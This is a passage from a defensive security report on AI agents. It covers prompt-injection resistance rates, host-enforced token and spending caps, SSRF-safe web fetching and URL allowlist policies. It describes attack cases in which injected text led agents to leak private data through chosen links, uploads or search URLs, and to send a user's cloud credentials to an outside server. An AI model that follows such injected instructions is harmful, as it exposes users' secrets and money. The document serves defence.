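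A model that resists injection lowers the chance of success for every attack chain that starts with hostile text, and models' resistance has improved quickly. In Gray Swan's tests of Opus 4.5, attack success rates against some rival models were as high as 92%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that in a Gray Swan benchmark of indirect injections, attackers succeeded after 15 attempts in 5.5% of cases against Opus 4.8, 2.8% against Fable 5, 2.6% against Mythos 5 and 2.0% against Opus 5. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models, Mythos 5.1 is the company's most robust model yet on the outside benchmark.

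The 2.0% for Opus 5 already covers 15 attempts, so the formula should not use it as the chance for a single attempt. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed about 0.13% of the time, and 50 attempts would succeed at least once only 6.5% of the time. Even that small chance could produce many victims if a text reached millions of agents.

Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 scenarios for browser agents. If those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, attackers' true success rate could be as high as 2.3%, but real attackers look for cases that the tests missed. Anthropic has tested its browser extension with a program that tries and combines many injection techniques. This is harder to resist than a fixed list of attacks, but the program draws on techniques that are already known to work.

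The setting can matter as much as the model. In a graphical interface, the attack success rate against Opus 4.6 after 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. An operator therefore can't assume that a rate measured in one product applies to another that uses the same model. Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, reports that an attack chain Rehberger published in August 2026 worked against Opus 5 in three or four of every five runs, although a fixed test of 72 scenarios had recorded no successes.

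## Limits on calls, tokens and spending

Even the most resistant models sometimes follow injected text, so an operator also needs limits that still hold after an attack succeeds. Limits on calls, tokens and spending don't depend on recognizing the attack. They also stop accidental loops, such as when an agent keeps trying to process a broken record.

### One answer and a whole loop

The most common limit caps how much a model may write in one answer. Anthropic calls this setting max_tokens, and OpenAI calls it max_output_tokens. The limit applies to each request separately, according to Anthropic's developer page *Task budgets*, so it does not limit the total tokens used in a loop. In the forty-call run described earlier, the model writes only about 100 tokens per call, so a limit of 1,000 tokens per answer would never take effect, and the run would still cost $2.58 for input alone.

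Limiting a loop requires a running total, and the host is best placed to keep it. A tool server doesn't have access to the user's budget, and a model provider measures tokens but not the task's progress. Zhang and colleagues argue that only the host has all this information and also decides whether to make another model call. The host should check the total after a tool returns its result and before the model reads that result, when the host can measure the next context and still block the call before it incurs a cost.

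A host that compares spending with the cap only after each call can exceed the cap on the last call. In *Budgets*, a tutorial for Anthropic's hosted agents (Avilla, 2026), a research agent with a cap of 10 cents spends 12 cents before it stops. The excess can be much larger when the context is long. At the illustrative price of $3 per million tokens, one call with a million tokens of context costs $3.

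The host can prevent this by reserving money before the call. Let B be the budget, C the amount already spent and R the amount reserved for other calls in progress. The host allows the next call only if

C + R + p·r_in + o_max·r_out ≤ B,

where p is the number of input tokens, o_max is the most the model may write, and r_in and r_out are the prices per token. When the call ends, the host replaces the reservation with the actual cost. The limit on a single answer is useful here, because without it the host could not work out the most a call might cost.

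Reserving money can stop a run too early. Suppose an agent has spent 85 cents of a $1 budget, and its next call has a context of 41,000 tokens and an output limit of 4,000. At the illustrative prices, the host has to reserve 18.3 cents, so it refuses the call because only 15 cents remain. If the model had written only a 100-token tool call, the total would have been 12.5 cents, which was within the budget. In Khan's tests, the default method reserved a median of 2.5 times the actual cost. Counting tokens with the provider's own tokenizer brought the reservation close to the actual cost but added one to two seconds per call.

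Khan also compared this method with existing ones, using a cap of about half a cent. The step limits in the frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen let spending reach up to 1,395% of the cap, or about 7.5 cents. The figure depends on the step limit and the model, but the test shows why a step limit can't replace a spending limit. Two tools that tracked cost after each call allowed one call too many. Khan's program, which reserves money before each call, never exceeded the cap.

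Khan excludes reasoning models from this guarantee because of their hidden reasoning tokens. OpenAI now documents that its limit includes reasoning tokens, so a host using OpenAI's models should be able to reserve enough for them.

Reservations matter most when several agents share a budget. If $1 remains and two agents each check whether they can afford a call costing up to $0.80, both get permission, and together they may spend up to $1.60. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, therefore distinguishes a check, which holds nothing back, from a reservation, which removes the amount from the shared budget until the call ends. If the host can't determine how much a call used, it charges the maximum. In Khan's test of parallel agents, agents sharing an unprotected counter overspent in all 30 runs, but none overspent when only one agent could change the counter at a time.

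### Four controls in the host

Zhang and colleagues combine four controls, which the host applies before each new model call. A token budget limits the input for a single turn and for the whole session. A growth alarm stops the run when the context suddenly becomes much longer. The third control caps the number of tool calls and the number of consecutive turns that use tools, and the fourth cuts off spending.

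The growth alarm compares each call's input with the previous one. If pₜ is the number of input tokens in call t, the increase is Δpₜ = pₜ − pₜ₋₁. The alarm stops the run if

Δpₜ > τ_abs, or if Δpₜ / p₁ > θ and Δpₜ > τ_min.

At the moderate setting, τ_abs is 10,000 tokens, θ is 3 and τ_min is 2,000 tokens. The first condition catches any very large addition. The second catches smaller additions that are more than three times as long as the first call's entire input. The 2,000-token minimum prevents false alarms in sessions that start with a very short context.

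| Limit | Strict | Moderate | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens per session | 20,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| Input tokens per turn | 8,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Growth between calls, in tokens | 5,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Growth relative to the first call | 2 times | 3 times | 10 times |
| Tool-using turns in a row | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Tool calls per turn | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Tool calls per session | 10 | 15 | 30 |
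| Spending per session | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.50 |

The forty-call run would not trigger the growth alarm at any of these settings, because its context grows by only 1,000 tokens at a time. At the moderate setting, the cap on consecutive tool turns would stop the run at the sixth turn, after it had spent about 8 cents on input. Without that cap, the run would exceed the spending limit on the seventh call.

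The researchers applied the controls to records of 41 multi-turn attacks. All three settings stopped every attack. In one version of the test, the growth alarm acted first in 40 of the 41 cases. When the researchers removed it, the other controls still stopped the attacks, but the amount that got through rose by a factor of 4 to 15 for five of the six attack types.

A much simpler rule, a fixed ceiling of 20,000 tokens, blocked all six attack types and stopped none of 1,050 harmless sessions. It acted later than the more complex method, at turn 4.7 on average instead of 2.3, and let through 26% of the attack's consumption instead of 5%. An operator who wants only one easy safeguard could reasonably start with this ceiling if the agent's normal tasks are short.

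Replaying old records can't show how an attacker would adapt to the controls, so Zhang and colleagues built seven sequences using knowledge of the moderate thresholds. In one, the context grew by 9,999 tokens per turn, just below the alarm threshold, and reached the single-turn limit on turn 3. Each of the four controls stopped at least one sequence, and the most expensive sequence cost 10.5 cents. An attacker who knows the limits can still waste about that much per session, or $105 over a thousand sessions. A thousand average attack sessions would otherwise cost $820, but the operator also needs a limit for the whole account.

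The controls also stopped 23 of 25 attack sessions on live models, and the provider's own limit on request size stopped the other two. In a separate setup using MCP, the controls blocked all 10 attacks and allowed all 20 harmless tasks to finish. These tasks took only four steps each, so they could not reach the moderate limit of five consecutive tool turns.

### Caps and long tasks

Legitimate work often takes more than five steps. Zhang and colleagues ran 60 legitimate workflows of 8 to 12 steps, including ordinary agent tasks such as debugging, policy reviews and project planning. The fixed cap interrupted every one at turn 6.

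The researchers then changed the depth cap to depend on how much the retained context grows, so an agent can take many steps if each adds little. The new rule interrupted none of the 60 workflows, and the four controls together still stopped all 41 recorded attacks. However, the researchers had used the same 60 workflows to design the rule, so they are not an independent test of it. An attacker who returns small results could presumably also continue longer under this rule, until the token budget or the spending limit stops the run.

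The spending limit of 10 cents still stopped 7 of the 60 workflows. Zhang and colleagues tried releasing more money as a task progressed, up to 13 cents at one checkpoint and 16 cents at another. The host verifies each milestone itself and ignores progress reports from the model or a tool, so an attacker can't obtain more money with a false report.

Agents completed 22 of 24 new workflows with these staged budgets and 13 with a fixed limit of 10 cents. The fixed limit interrupted nine workflows, all after they had reached nine of ten milestones. Average cost was 11.3 cents with staged budgets and 9.9 cents with the fixed limit. A fixed limit of 16 cents might have worked just as well, so the comparison does not show that checking progress helped. A slightly low limit can still waste a lot of money, since the operator paid for nine workflows that were almost finished.

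### One budget for each subtask

A limit on a whole session lets an attacker use up the entire allowance on one early step. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) divides the task into subtasks, each with its own budget. A customer-service agent's subtasks might be finding a booking, changing the flight and refunding the difference.

The host fixes the list of subtasks and their order before the run, and the agent can't add any. When the agent finishes a subtask, the host checks the result against the company's own records, such as the booking database. If the result is right, the host opens the next subtask and gives it one budget. Retrying, restarting or renaming the subtask doesn't renew that budget. The host also replaces the earlier conversation with a short set of facts, so a padded result from one subtask isn't carried into the next.

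To set the budgets, the researchers first ran agents on ordinary tasks in each field, such as airline bookings or retail orders. They took a high estimate of what a subtask needed, based on the 95th percentile, and added a 2% margin. Every subtask in a field gets at least this amount. This allows for demanding subtasks, but it gives easy ones a considerable surplus that an attacker can use.

Before each model call, the host reserves tokens for the complete input and the longest permitted answer. If a request has 10,000 input tokens and the answer may be 16,000 tokens long, the host reserves 26,000. If the model writes only 500, the other 15,500 return to the subtask's budget. At every moment, the total allowance H equals

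H = S + P + A_sub + A_free + A_rec,

where S is what the run has spent, P is what the host has reserved for calls in progress, A_sub is the unspent money in subtask budgets, and A_free is what the host has not yet assigned. The last term, A_rec, is a recovery pool. The quantities here are tokens, so "money" is only an analogy. Since none of the terms can be negative, spending can't exceed H as long as the host measures tokens correctly and every call goes through it.

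The recovery pool contains 10% of the total allowance. If a subtask runs out of tokens or stops making progress, the host can use the pool to restart it from the last verified state, without the suspicious content. All subtasks share the pool and a limit of three attempts per run. Retries can't refill the pool, so an attacker can't obtain fresh budgets by causing repeated failures.

Chen and colleagues tested this system on 127 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, a collection of tests in which agents talk to simulated users and call tools. The comparison agent had the same list of subtasks but none of the new controls. Without an attack, both agents completed 76% of the tasks with the model Qwen3.8-Flash and used almost the same number of tokens. The table shows the results for the heaviest version of each attack.

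| Attack | Tokens without the controls | Tokens with them | Reduction | Task success without and with the controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One oversized tool result (512 KiB) | 912,800 | About 211,000 | 76.9% | 3 points lower with the controls |
| Four additions to the context (128 KiB each) | 274,700 | 212,800 | 22.5% | 57% and 43% |
| Four false timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5.1% | 43% and 48% |

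The reductions are uneven partly because the attacks differ in strength. A normal run used about 179,000 tokens, and four false errors added only 39,000. The controls removed about 96% of the tokens added by the oversized result, 65% of those added by the additional context and 30% of those added by the false errors. They may have saved least on the false errors because a few retries fit within a generous subtask budget. The test also stopped after four errors. A hostile tool could keep returning them, and a firm budget would then save much more.

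The fall in task success from 57% to 43% is a serious drawback. In that test, the controls saved 62,000 tokens per task, or about 19 cents at $3 per million. For a company whose customers are waiting for a refund, that saving could easily be too small to justify the extra failures. The five-point gain under false errors also did not appear with a second model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which completed fewer tasks with the controls under the heaviest error attack. Under the largest oversized result, the controls cut DeepSeek's token use by about 74%, much the same as with Qwen.

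The system suits work that a company can divide into known steps and check in a database. It would be hard to use for open-ended research, where nobody knows the subtasks in advance and no record shows whether the agent has finished.

### Turning a large bill into an outage

A hard cap gives an attacker an easy way to end a task. The attacker only has to use up the allowance, rather than spend hundreds of dollars of the victim's money, and the host then stops the task. Kelly and colleagues raised this problem for serverless computing, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an attack on a capped agent can interrupt its task.

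A system that detects an attack and simply stops may protect the budget but fail most of its users. When Chen and colleagues switched off the recovery pool, the agent completed only 21% of tasks under additions to the context, 23% under oversized results and 31% under false errors, averaged over all strengths of attack. With the pool, it completed 58%, 64% and 55% respectively.

How much a cap helps an attacker depends on what they control. Someone who runs the only tool that can complete the task could already make it fail by returning nothing, so a cap gives them little extra power. An attacker who controls one web page among many gains more, because that page can use up a low cap and stop the whole task. Without the cap, the agent might waste some money on the page but still answer from other sources. A separate limit on each tool or source would preserve part of the budget for the others.

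Pausing a run also does less harm than ending it. When Avilla's agent reached its 10-cent cap, the session stopped but kept its files and conversation. Avilla raised the cap to $5, and the agent resumed where it had stopped and finished at a total cost of $1.83. Someone must notice the pause and decide whether the work is worth more money. If a program raises the cap every time, the attacker again has an open-ended budget, much as Jenkins's agent did when his account kept charging his card.

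Some software handles the end of a run less well. Khan quotes a maintainer of OpenAI's Agents SDK, a kit for building agents, as saying "We don't have anything amazing here right now" about what happens when an agent reaches its turn limit.

Operators can also give each session its own allowance, so that an attacker who exhausts it stops only one user's task. A shared quota is still necessary against many simultaneous attacks, but it should be well above normal use, and the system should warn the operator before the quota takes effect.

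### Limits in current products

Some of these controls are built into existing products. The table lists limits that Anthropic, OpenAI and Docker (which makes tools for packaging and running software) document for their products. The entry for the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's kit for building agents, comes from Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*.

| Product | Limit | What it covers | Main gap |
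|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's model interface | Output tokens | One request | Does not bound a loop |
| Anthropic's task budgets | Tokens | The whole loop | Advice to the model, not an enforced limit |
| Anthropic's hosted agents | Dollars | One session, including subagents | Can overshoot by one request |
| Claude Agent SDK | Turns or dollars | One agent run | Both are off by default |
| OpenAI's model interface | Output tokens | One response | Does not bound a loop |
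| OpenAI's model interface | Tool calls | OpenAI's built-in tools, within one response | Does not cover the developer's own tools |
| Docker Agent | Dollars | One session, including delegated work | Restarting the software resets the count |

A task budget gives the model a countdown of its remaining tokens, which it uses to plan its work, but Anthropic describes the budget as "a soft hint, not a hard cap". The countdown includes each tool result only once, even though the host sends the result again with every later call. In the forty-call run, the countdown would fall by about 43,000 tokens while the provider billed for 860,000 tokens of input. A budget that is too low may lead the model to refuse the task or stop early. Task budgets can help an uncompromised agent finish neatly, but they rely on the judgment of the model that an attacker is trying to mislead.

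The spending limit for hosted agents is much stronger because Anthropic's platform enforces it. It counts tokens at list price, so a customer with a discount reaches the limit before spending that amount. It doesn't count separate fees for other services. A developer has to set the limit when creating the session and can't add it later.

OpenAI's limit on tool calls may not always have worked as documented. In the forum post *Max_tool_calls being ignored*, a developer using OpenAI's deep research models reports setting a maximum of 5 calls and often seeing more than 100 completed searches. This is one user's account of older models, but it gives operators good reason to test a limit before relying on it.

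Agent frameworks offer limits as well. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists a maximum number of iterations in LangChain and CrewAI, a recursion limit in LangGraph, a turn limit in OpenAI's Agents SDK and stopping conditions in AutoGen. These mainly cap the number of steps, so a few very long calls can still cost a lot. Developers can also switch them off, set them too high or apply them to the wrong part of the program.

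### Who sets the limits

Zhang and colleagues looked for such safeguards in public code for MCP servers and the software that carries their messages. They chose 100 repositories at random and read the matching code in full in the 95 that were still public. They could verify a safeguard in only 17 of the 95 (17.9%). Nine limited steps or calls, seven the rate of requests, five size and one cost. Some had more than one kind of limit, but none had all four. The true share among similar repositories is probably between 12% and 27%.

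The low figure is less alarming than it appears. An MCP server normally doesn't have access to the agent's full context or budget, so most of these controls belong in the host, which the audit did not cover. Operators may also set limits in configuration outside the public code. The maintainers of the MCP Python SDK, a kit for writing MCP software in Python, closed the researchers' report of the problem for a similar reason. They said that the host application is responsible for limiting how tool results return to the model, and that their software doesn't feed results back itself.

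The maintainers are right that the host makes the spending decision. A server could still help by limiting the size of its replies, but a hostile server would not, so the host would need its own limit anyway. But this makes every developer who builds a host responsible for limiting spending, including those who start with the Claude Agent SDK and never turn on its limits.

Hou and colleagues used a program to search 6,549 public agent repositories for loops that could repeat costly steps without an effective limit. It reported 74, and manual review confirmed 68 of them in 47 projects, less than 1% of the repositories. But the program finds only loops that are visible in the code, and the researchers do not know how many it missed. They confirmed the loops by reading code, so an attacker would still have to find an input that keeps each one running.

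One of the 68 shows how a developer's limit can fail to stop a loop. In Bisheng, a platform for building AI applications, the code that connects to models from the company Moonshot contains its own loop. As long as the model keeps requesting web searches, the code adds each request to the conversation and calls the model again. The surrounding framework treats all of this as a single model call, so a limit on the framework's iterations would count the entire loop as one step. A limit would have to be inside the loop, immediately before the call to Moonshot, to stop it.

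## Limits on where tools may connect

Spending limits can't stop a data leak or a request to a private server, because either may take only one cheap call. To prevent these attacks, the operator has to restrict where tools may connect. A fetcher can use fixed rules to block addresses that are off limits to every outsider, such as those of internal servers. For the rest of the web, the operator needs a policy, and Anthropic and OpenAI have chosen different ones.

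### One request through a safe fetcher

When a chat assistant calls a tool to open a web page, the tool first parses the address, splitting it into a protocol, server name, port and path. Different parsers can split an unusual address differently. If the safety check uses one parser and the download uses another, an attacker can write an address that points to a harmless server under the first parser and an internal one under the second. *CWE-918*, a guide to SSRF for developers, recommends using the same parser for both.

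The fetcher then accepts only the web protocols, http and https. Other protocols can give access to files on the fetcher's own disk, which is how the screenshot tool described earlier returned pictures of local files. Accepting only the usual website ports also stops an attacker from using the fetcher to look for other programs running on a server.

Next, the fetcher looks up the server's name in the domain name system (DNS) and gets one or more numerical addresses. It refuses the request if any of them belongs to the fetcher's own computer, a private network or the range that contains the cloud metadata service. Checking only the name would miss many attacks, because anyone who owns a domain can point it at a private address. Searching the text for forbidden numbers also fails, because an address can be written in several forms, including hexadecimal. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best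 Practices* advises developers not to write this check by hand, because custom parsers often miss such forms.

Cornucopia's *Server-Side Request Forgery (SSRF)* reproduces OWASP's advice to permit only listed destinations and never rely on a list of forbidden ones. A general browsing tool can't follow this advice, because it has to open any public site. Blocking private address ranges after the DNS lookup is still much safer than matching the URL's text, because the ranges are few and publicly defined. The operator also has to block any internal servers that have public IP addresses but trust requests from the company's own network.

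The fetcher must then connect to the exact IP address it checked. Otherwise, an attacker can use DNS rebinding, in which the attacker's domain resolves to a harmless address at the first lookup and a private one at the second. If the fetcher repeats the lookup after the check, it connects to the private server even though the check succeeded. When connecting to the checked address, the fetcher still sends the original domain name so that the right website responds and its security certificate matches.

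A redirect sends the tool to a new address, which also has to be checked. GCVE's *CWE-918*, a database page of SSRF flaws, lists one from April 2026 in a LangChain component that splits web pages into sections. The component checked the first address but followed redirects without checking them.

The checks also have to come before the request. Billieres describes MCP client code that opened an address supplied by a tool server and only afterward checked whether the reply matched that server. By then, an internal service could already have received the request.

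Once the connection is open, the fetcher limits the size of the reply and the total time, which stops endless streams and very slow servers. Docker's fetching tool waits 30 seconds by default, but a tool call can change that number. Because injected text can influence tool calls, a host also needs a maximum that no call can exceed. Anthropic's tool lets developers limit how many tokens of a page reach the model, but *Web fetch tool* notes that the limit does not apply to PDFs. Anthropic estimates that a 500-kilobyte research paper is about 125,000 tokens, which would cost about 38 cents to read once at an illustrative price of $3 per million tokens.

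The last check limits requests to each destination, which was missing in the ChatGPT flood. If the fetcher counts requests only by domain name, an attacker can get around the limit by registering many names that point to the victim's server. Counting by IP address prevents this, but it can also slow down unrelated websites that share a server. A fetcher can use both counts, with a higher limit for each IP address than for each name.

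Some widely available tools already include several of these checks. OpenClaw's *Web fetch* accepts only web protocols, blocks private hosts and rechecks redirects. Docker's tool blocks private addresses unless the developer permits them.

These protections cover only requests that go through the fetcher. An agent with a command line can download a page with a different program. The operator can close this gap with an egress proxy, a separate program that handles all outgoing traffic, and a firewall that blocks any connection that bypasses the proxy. The proxy usually looks up server names itself, so it has to check the numerical addresses too.

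### What MCP requires

MCP's specification and security guidance use "must" for requirements and "should" for advice that a developer may set aside for a good reason. The table covers the parts on SSRF and the safe handling of login addresses.

| Who | Situation | Must | Should |
|---|---|---|---|
| A client running on a server | It fetches addresses needed for a login | Consider SSRF and take appropriate measures | Require https, block private addresses and check redirects |
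| The operator of such a client | The client connects to outside servers | No specific duty | Consider an egress proxy |
| Any client | It opens a login page | Reject dangerous protocols and avoid opening the page through a command line | Check against a list of permitted protocols |
| A login server | It fetches a client's description | Consider the risks listed in a related login standard | Consider SSRF |

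The main requirement is to consider the risk and respond appropriately. Each specific network check is only advice because, according to the guidance, the right protections depend on the network. For example, a developer testing a login server on the same computer needs to connect to the loopback address, which a public service should block. But a requirement this general is hard to test, and developers can claim to meet it with very different protections.

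The last row of the table has become more important because the July 2026 version of MCP discourages the older way of registering clients and prefers that a client identify itself with a web address. The login server fetches the client's description from that address, so it now fetches from addresses supplied by strangers. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification directs developers to the SSRF risk and recommends, but does not require, that they consider it.

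These rules cover addresses used for logins, not addresses that a model passes to a page-fetching tool. For the latter, *MCP Security Considerations* (Syed, 2026) proposes a stricter rule that servers must treat every input in a tool call as untrusted. The proposal is an individual's draft, not an adopted standard, so servers are not required to follow it. The draft cites several public reports of SSRF in a page-fetching server from MCP's own collection of example servers.

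Published advice also helps only if developers implement it. CraftedSignal's *CVE-2026-45609* describes a security framework for MCP that lacked the SSRF protections in MCP's guidance and opened untrusted login addresses without verifying them.

### Choosing which addresses to permit

A fixed allowlist lets tools connect only to sites the operator chose in advance. Nothing the model reads can change the list. In Silent Egress, a similar control stopped every leak, while warnings to the model did not. An allowlist suits an assistant with a narrow job, such as the concert hall's, which needs only the hall's own website.

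A research assistant limited to such a list would be nearly useless. A list can also permit more than its author intended. In Anthropic's tool, an entry for a domain includes its subdomains, so if a hosting company gives each customer a subdomain, an entry for its domain permits every customer's site. Anthropic also warns about domain names with look-alike letters from other alphabets. An operator who copies such a name into the list permits a different site from the one intended.

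Another policy permits only addresses that the user typed or a search returned. It works on any site and needs no maintenance. It also blocks the simplest kind of leak, because the model can't add a secret to an address that already exists. However, the agent can't follow links or fill in part of an address, such as a date in a query to a public database.

OpenAI's policy lets an agent open an address automatically if the address is already known to be public. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a crawler that records addresses on the open web without access to anyone's conversations, so an address it has recorded is unlikely to contain a particular user's secret. The agent can therefore follow links and read obscure sites without interrupting the user. However, new pages and unlisted documents fail the test even when they are harmless, and few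 operators could maintain an index large enough to use this policy.

Asking the user has an advantage over any automatic rule, because only the user knows whether sharing something is acceptable. OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links* gives the example of a link to a car-search site that includes the user's city. Including the city discloses where the user lives, but it also makes the link useful.

However, people approve requests too readily. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes better evidence from a controlled study published by Anthropic. In that study, 1,053 paid developers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary permission requests,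 and only 13.6% refused it.

Anthropic used the study to support its automatic approval system, which would have blocked 89% of the commands. Paid testers may also be less careful than people protecting their own files. Still, a long web address is probably no easier to judge than a dangerous command. User approval works best for rare exceptions, when the request shows exactly what data the tool would send.

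The table shows how the three automatic policies would treat some typical requests, assuming that none of the sites is on the allowlist.

| Request | Fixed allowlist | Typed by the user or found by search | Already public |
|---|---|---|---|
| An article that a search returned | Refused | Allowed | Allowed if indexed |
| A link inside that article | Refused | Refused | Allowed if indexed |
| An unlisted document whose link the user pasted | Refused | Allowed | Refused or needs approval |
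| An attacker's address with a password added | Refused | Refused | Refused or needs approval |
| One of many pages an attacker prepared in advance | Refused | Allowed only if a search returned it | Allowed if indexed |

### Anthropic's rule and OpenAI's

Anthropic's developer documentation describes a policy that is looser than allowing only typed and searched addresses. Claude can also open addresses from earlier fetches and from the results of the developer's own tools, but not addresses it has composed itself. Anthropic's software enforces this rule outside the model, so it holds even after an injection succeeds. The fetch tool also refuses private addresses and any address longer than 250 characters.

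Ayush Paul's attack exploited the tool's permission to follow links on pages it had already fetched. Claude revealed private data through the links it chose on a hostile page. Willison (2026), in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, reports that Anthropic paid Paul no reward because it had already found the problem internally. Anthropic fixed the problem by stopping the tool from following such links.

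dyb, in *The Read-Only Lie*, objects that Anthropic closed one channel and left the condition behind it in place. The objection has some force, because Claude still has some choice of which address to open. However, a search engine's results are much harder for an attacker to arrange than the links on the attacker's own page.

The version for developers may still have the gap. Anthropic's documentation still permits addresses from earlier fetches. That documentation lists Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 among the supported models but does not mention Opus 5, so it may be older than the fix. A developer whose application handles private data should test the behavior before relying on it.

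Willison had pointed out another weakness when the tool first appeared in September 2025. Developers often put untrusted text, such as an email, into the user's message, and any address in that email then counts as one the user provided. The attacker still can't get Claude to add a secret to the address, but an email with a prepared set of links could in principle work much as Paul's page did. To prevent this, the developer has to keep pasted text separate from what the user typed.

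OpenAI's rule permits more browsing, since its agents can follow any link already in the index. If an address is missing, the agent has to try another site or the user has to approve a warning. OpenAI chose this over a list of trusted sites partly because a trusted site may redirect the agent elsewhere. It also expected a strict list to produce so many false alarms that users would click through them without thinking.

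The rule might not stop an attack like Paul's. An attacker could publish 1,000 pages, wait for the crawler to record them, and then get an agent to choose among them. Each choice could stand for three digits, so two requests could reveal a six-digit code. OpenAI's description of the rule does not address this case, though the company may have other controls that would catch it.

OpenAI has a further check called Safe Url. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), most attempts to steal data from ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. When the model is fooled, Safe Url is meant to detect when information from the conversation is about to be sent to a third party. ChatGPT then shows the user that information and asks for approval, or blocks the request. The check also covers browsing in OpenAI's Atlas browser and searches by its Deep Research agent.

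This approval step is better than Aider's, which asked about an address without warning that it was internal. OpenAI also had good reason not to rely on refusals, because one injection that outside researchers reported in 2025 worked in half of its tests.

Under this policy, ChatGPT prompts users to approve every link to a site whose owner has asked OpenAI not to catalog it. An owner who blocks the crawler to save traffic may therefore also discourage visitors.

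In June 2026, OpenAI began offering a stricter setting, Lockdown Mode, which limits outgoing requests that could carry data to an attacker. Even with the setting on, injected text can still reach the model through stored copies of web pages or uploaded files and distort its answers. Willison welcomed the setting because its limits don't depend on a model's judgment, but he inferred from its existence that ChatGPT's normal settings don't robustly prevent leaks. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said it was for people at elevated risk, who would accept losing some functions.

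For an agent with access to private data, Anthropic's rule after the fix is the safer of the two ordinary settings because it leaves an attacker fewer addresses to prepare. OpenAI's rule is more useful for research that depends on following links. Neither company gives a leak rate for its rule, so this comparison is based on how the rules work, not measured results.

### When a permitted site passes data on

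A list of permitted sites controls which servers a tool can contact, but a permitted server may offer functions that an attacker can use. Anthropic learned this from the Claude Cowork attack described earlier, in which the agent uploaded a user's files to an attacker's account through Anthropic's own interface. The list worked as designed, since Cowork needs that interface to run. Anthropic concluded that permitting a domain means permitting every function available through it.

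Anthropic could not fix this by removing its own domain from the list, so it added a proxy inside Cowork's virtual machine (an isolated computer simulated in software). The proxy passes only requests that carry that session's own login token, which blocks requests made with the attacker's key. It has to run inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. The general remedy is to permit only particular accounts and functions on a site, which takes more work than listing the site's name.

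A search tool can also leak data. Willison describes a September 2025 attack on an agent in Notion, a program for notes and company documents. Hidden text in a PDF led the agent to put clients' names and revenue into a web address and submit it to the search tool, which accepted addresses as well as search terms. An operator who had disabled page fetching but not this tool would still have been exposed.

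Permitted sites can also carry hostile text, because many trustworthy sites publish material from strangers. In Anthropic's example, a GitHub connector passes every malware check, then loads a project's README that contains an injection. Auditing the connector does not make the files it loads safe. Anthropic therefore recommends inspecting tool results before the model reads them, because afterward the log may contain only a successful, authorized request.

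### Keeping secrets away from untrusted pages

A part of a system that reads hostile pages cannot leak secrets it does not hold, wherever it connects. For example, a developer can split a travel assistant into two parts. The first is a model that reads hotel websites. It receives only the city and the dates, and it returns a price and the number of free rooms in fixed fields. The second part holds the user's payment details, never reads the websites, and may connect only to the booking service.

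A hostile hotel page can still make the first model report a false price. But a field that accepts only a number cannot carry an instruction to the second part, and the first model does not have the payment details. This protection depends on restricting what each part can send the other. An injection can travel in a free-text summary from the first model, and Anthropic warns that the danger grows if the system trusts such a summary more than the original page because it came from one of its own agents. The second part may also include private details in its requests to the first model if it can write them as free text.

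Credentials are easier to keep away from an agent than documents are, because an agent rarely needs to read a password to do its work. Cowork keeps the user's credentials outside the virtual machine and gives each session a limited token that Anthropic can revoke separately. For coding agents that must see credentials, Willison recommends test accounts with strict spending limits, so that a theft can't lead to a huge bill.

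An internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 shows why limits on connections matter even with a capable model. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that included, among ordinary setup steps, an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The runs all repeated one successful prompt, so the rate does not apply to such attacks in general. Because the instruction came from the user, the model's defenses had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outgoing connections would have stopped the attack.

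Some tasks are hard to divide, such as answering email, where an assistant has to read a stranger's message and often the user's private correspondence to write one reply. The developer can keep passwords away from the assistant, but not the correspondence it needs for the reply. The most practical protection is to limit where the assistant can send data, for example by letting it save drafts but not send them or load outside images.
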